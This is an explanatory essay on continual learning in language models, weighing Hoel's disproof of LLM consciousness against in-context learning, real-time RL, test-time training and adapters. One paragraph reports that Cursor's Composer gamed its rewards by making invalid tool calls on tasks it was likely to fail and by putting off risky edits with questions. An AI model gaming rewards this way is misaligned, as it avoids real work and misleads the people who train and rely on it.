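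*Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious* objects that nobody could build the table. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, while the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Hoel needs the table only as a possibility, so the strength of this objection depends on whether a theory has to apply to things that can't exist.

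*Hoel's Disproof of LLM Consciousness* reports an objection from another critic, Cerullo, who calls the requirement of continual learning "nearly tautological" and sees no principled reason to treat a history stored in weights differently from one stored in the context. The article suggests Hoel could answer that the same weights process the first token and the ten-thousandth.

### What counts as the input

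Suppose Alex uses a service that stores the conversation, so the app sends only the latest message. Alex asks, "What did I say I work on?", then mentions working on machine learning, then asks the same question again. The second answer differs from the first because of an earlier input, so the service is not static by Hoel's definition. A server together with its cache isn't static either, if only the new tokens count as its input.

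Hoel anticipates part of this. He accepts that a lookup table with a stored history is no longer static, but replies that the history is another kind of input. The person the table was supposed to replace does not receive that input, he argues, so the table fails as a substitute. He also limits his disproof to "baseline" models, such as the original GPT-4 without additional software.

The reply works only for the weights alone, because the history comes from outside them. Calling the history an input to the service treats something inside the service as if it were outside, since Alex sent one sentence and the company's own software supplied the rest. The same reasoning would make a brain static, even though people learn. If the strengths of all its synapses at a given moment counted as part of its input, the same sentence with the same synapses would always produce the same response, apart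 from chance.

Hoel mentions a better reason only briefly. Geoffrey Hinton uses the term "mortal computation" for computation that is inseparable from the hardware that performs it. Hoel suggests a similar idea, "mortal learning", in which an experience changes the system without anything reading or writing a separate memory. Brains seem to learn this way, whereas a chatbot's history can be deleted without changing anything else.

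This is a real difference, but if memory has to be inseparable from the hardware, continual learning on an ordinary computer wouldn't qualify either. The weights of a language model are also numbers in a file that programs read and write. Even if a model trained itself after every conversation, its owner could copy it or go back to last week's version. Defenders of the strict view therefore need another reason to count only changes to the weights as memory, such as how long a change lasts or how much of the system's behaviour it affects.

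### Examples in the prompt as a temporary change of weights

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt. Given the pairs "cat, tac" and "dog, god", followed by "frog", it can answer "gorf". Its weights stay the same, but *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that the examples have the same effect on the output as a particular change of weights would.

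In a transformer layer, the output of attention goes into a small network whose first step is to multiply it by a matrix of weights, W. Let *a* be the output of attention for the latest token on its own, and *c* the output when the examples come before it. With the examples, the layer computes Wc. To get the same result without them, the weights have to change by some ΔW so that

(W + ΔW)a = Wc

The smallest change that does this, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

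ΔW = W(c − a)aᵀ / |a|²

where |a| is the length of *a*. For example, let W have the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and let the examples shift the output of attention from a = (1, 0) to c = (1, 2). With the examples, the result is Wc = (2, 2). The formula gives a ΔW with the rows (0, 0) and (2, 0), so the altered weights have the rows (2, 0) and (2, 1). Multiplying them by *a* also gives (2, 2).

Dherin and colleagues checked a fuller version of this formula on a ten-layer transformer that had learned to predict numbers from a linear rule. The ordinary run and the run with altered weights and no examples differed by about one millionth. They also trained the model's weights on the same examples in the usual way, which reduced the error at a similar rate to the implied changes and changed the weights in a similar direction.

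The model never computes ΔW, which belongs to a different calculation with the same output. The formula holds for any prompt, even in an untrained model with random weights, so on its own it doesn't show that the model has learned anything. The evidence for learning is the comparison with real training, which used small models and simple numerical tasks. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the mathematics but leaves models trained on language to future work.

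The most important limit for the strict view is that each new token needs its own ΔW. Suppose the examples shift attention's output for another token from (0, 1) to (0, 3). The correct result is then (0, 3), but the altered weights from the first case give (0, 1). Dherin and colleagues did find a single fixed change that approximated the effect of a set of examples. They calculated it from up to 100 queries, and it also worked fairly well on new queries, but they tried this only on a single-layer model.

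Within one call, text in the prompt can have some of the same effects as changing the weights. This supports Cerullo's objection for a single reply. But the effect ends when the text is gone, unless someone saves an approximate ΔW and adds it to the weights. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* allows that examples in a prompt can imitate a few steps of training, but denies that they can imitate millions.

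### Models that change while people use them

Some deployed models do learn from use. The slowest route is periodic retraining. OpenAI, for example, trains later models partly on conversations from users who have left the relevant setting on. The coding company Cursor, by contrast, updates its Composer model as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL* dates the announcement to March 2026.

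In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using the current version of Composer and turns their reactions into rewards. It uses these to adjust all the weights, checks whether the new version has lost any abilities, and releases it if the results are good. In a comparison on live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in their code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

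Composer also learned things that Cursor didn't intend. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, so Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a penalty. Later it put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the rewards in both cases.

Using Composer therefore changes the model itself, as the strict view requires. But each change combines the experience of many people and goes to everyone. If Alex rejects an edit on Monday, Tuesday's version may be very slightly better at predicting what programmers want, but it has no record of Alex or the rejected edit. This is more like Molaison's practice with the star than like remembering a conversation. Cursor was also exploring versions for particular organisations, which would narrow the group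 but still not single out Alex.

If frequent updates change the weights during a long conversation, the server has to recompute the cache. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also warns of consequences for alignment research that assumes fixed weights. The results of a safety test on one version may not hold for another that appears five hours later.

### Learning during a single input

In test-time training, a model trains on its input while processing it, adjusting some of its weights to predict that text better. NVIDIA describes a version called TTT-E2E, which its developers tested on models with 3 billion parameters. NVIDIA compares the method to how people improve with experience even though they forget details. For example, a student may not recall the first word of their first machine learning lecture but can still have learned from it.

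Test-time training does change the model's weights for a particular input, but the changes need not last. In-place test-time training, one of eight methods compared in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), resets the weights between inputs. In one experiment, the methods learned from company filings, year by year, to predict whether a share price would rise. In-place training averaged 46.9% and never clearly moved away from its starting level, because it couldn't carry anything from one filing to the next. *Continual Learning Exam* counts test-time training as a contribution to continual learning only if the model keeps the useful changes.

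When such weights are reset, they behave much like a recurrent state, which a Gated DeltaNet layer also updates by something close to a training step. Whether a system has memory in the strict sense therefore depends on whether the change lasts beyond the input that caused it, not on whether the changed values are called "weights".

Other designs build faster and slower learning into the network. Titans, for instance, has a memory module that is a small network whose weights change as the model reads. The Hope architecture of Behrouz and colleagues combines a self-modifying version of Titans with a series of modules that update at different rates. Fast modules take in new material, and some of it passes to slower, more stable ones when it is reactivated.

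*Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) gives two reasons why this transfer isn't enough for robust continual learning. The transfer mainly strengthens what the model retrieves repeatedly, and it depends on the current context, so it can miss how new knowledge relates to older knowledge. Behrouz and colleagues also see forgetting as a natural result of compression, because a network with limited capacity has to discard some information to make room for more.

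In November 2026, a team led by Jiajun Fan reported a model that edits its own weights. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the 27-billion-parameter model examined its failures on mathematics problems and found an internal pattern that separated finished answers from those that ran out of tokens. The model weakened that pattern in its weights, and its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) adds that the team had the model repair a broken version, and quotes the team's conclusion that the barrier between training and use is "a limit of our tools, not a property of intelligence."

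The experiment shows that a model can make a lasting and useful change to itself without a conventional training run. But the model learned from a set of graded answers, not from months of conversation with someone like Alex.

### Changes for one person

A provider could give every user a separate copy of the weights, but this would be expensive. A 33-billion-parameter model takes up about 66 GB, so copies for a million users would need about 66 million GB. Servers also save work by running many people's requests through the same weights at once, which separate copies would prevent.

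A method that takes less computation is to leave the main weights alone and train a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. A common type, LoRA, stores the changes to a weight matrix as two narrow tables. For a matrix of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, tables with a width of 8 hold 65,536 numbers in total, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. A comment on the LessWrong essay mentions Doc-to-LoRA, which the company Sakana AI published in February 2026. It uses a trained network to produce an adapter from a document almost at once. The essayist doesn't accept this as "real" continual learning either.

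Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* describes a start-up, Engram, that wants to put a team's knowledge into a model's weights, so that the model knows a company as well as someone who has worked there for several years. This is an investor's account of a plan, so it shows that people want customer-specific weights but not how well such weights work.

| Method | What changes | How often | Who gets the change | Earlier ability lost |
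|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic retraining on chats | All the weights, in a new version | With each new version | Everyone who uses that version | Varies by version |
| Composer | All the weights | As often as every five hours | Everyone who uses Composer | Cursor tests for losses but gives no figure |
| In-place test-time training | A small part of the weights | During each input | Only that input | None that lasts, because of the reset |
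| Titans and Hope | Memory modules inside the network | As the model reads, at different rates in Hope | Depends on how a provider runs the model | Some, since the modules have limited capacity |
| Adapter for one customer | A small set of additional weights | Whenever someone trains or generates a new one | One customer | None in the main weights, though a new adapter can lose what an old one held |

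### How much an update erases

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* measures such losses directly. After a model has learned several tasks in turn, the researchers compare its final score on each earlier task with its score just after learning that task. The average difference is called backward transfer. If a model's score on its first task fell from 60% to 50% and its score on the second from 70% to 65% by the time it had learned a third, backward transfer would be

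((50 − 60) + (65 − 70)) / 2 = −7.5 percentage points

In one experiment, Qwen3-8B learned to use tools, then to answer questions about finance, then about biology. Of the methods tested, only SDFT, which trains each new version partly to imitate the previous one, ended with all three scores at or above their starting levels. GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights, produced a large gain on finance and then lost nearly all of it during the biology stage. Rewriting a prompt can therefore erase an ability, just as changing weights can.

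The ranking was different when the model had to keep up with changing facts. The researchers took facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia and checked whether the model learned them without losing facts that had stayed the same. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 with SDFT and from 0.32 to 0.26 with GEPA. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, did better at learning the changes while preserving the rest, but its accuracy dropped on the share price task, where the rewards were noisy.

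These figures show that a method of updating weights can protect a model's skills while damaging its knowledge of facts. A provider that let a model learn from every conversation would have to check both. The figures all come from one fairly small model, so they don't establish which method would work best in a current product.

Adapting the prompt as well as the weights may reduce the damage that weight updates do. *Learning, Fast and Slow* describes a method that keeps details of the current task in an optimised prompt while the weights change more slowly. Models trained this way drifted up to 70% less from the original model than those trained with reinforcement learning alone, forgot less and adapted better to the next task. The strict view would count only the weight changes as memory, even though the weights retained more because the prompt held some of the task details.

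### What demonstration would satisfy the strict view

*You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* proposes a large-scale test of continual learning. If a data centre full of geniuses were sealed off for the equivalent of 100 years, whoever opened it would find new sciences and new schools of philosophy. AI systems that could do the same would be capable of continual learning in the essay's sense. In a smaller version of the test, a model is given a textbook on an entirely unfamiliar science in its context window and must understand, criticise and extend that science without changing its weights. The essay predicts that the model would fail, but reports no experiment.

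*Continual Learning Exam* offers a more practical test of learning from experience. Each of its 120 tasks is a series of five work assignments that build on one another, and an agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. All 17 agent configurations had fixed weights but could keep notes and skills. The best, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. The exam didn't test whether changing the weights would have helped.

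Notes can improve performance. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, a written playbook from earlier attempts raised Qwen-32B's success on three-step tasks in a web app from 32.4% to 46.5%. Convincing evidence for the strict view therefore has to rule out notes as the source of any improvement.

Experimenters could take two copies of one model and have one work with Alex for a month and the other with someone else, with both updating their weights as they went. They would then delete every transcript, note, cache and recurrent state, and send both copies the same new requests. If only Alex's copy suggested gluten-free restaurants and was also better at the problems Alex works on, the difference would have to be in the weights. Testing both copies on their original abilities would show what they had lost during the month. Repeating the procedure for a year would show whether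 later learning built on earlier learning.

Composer already meets part of this standard, because a new version performs better without any notes about the users it learned from. But no copy of it belongs to Alex. In-place test-time training would fail at the deletion step. An adapter trained on Alex's conversations might recall the gluten, but someone could remove the adapter and leave the original network unchanged. People who hold the strict view would have to say whether being removable disqualifies the adapter. If it does, they require more than a lasting change of weights, since anyone with an earlier copy of a model's file can undo that too.
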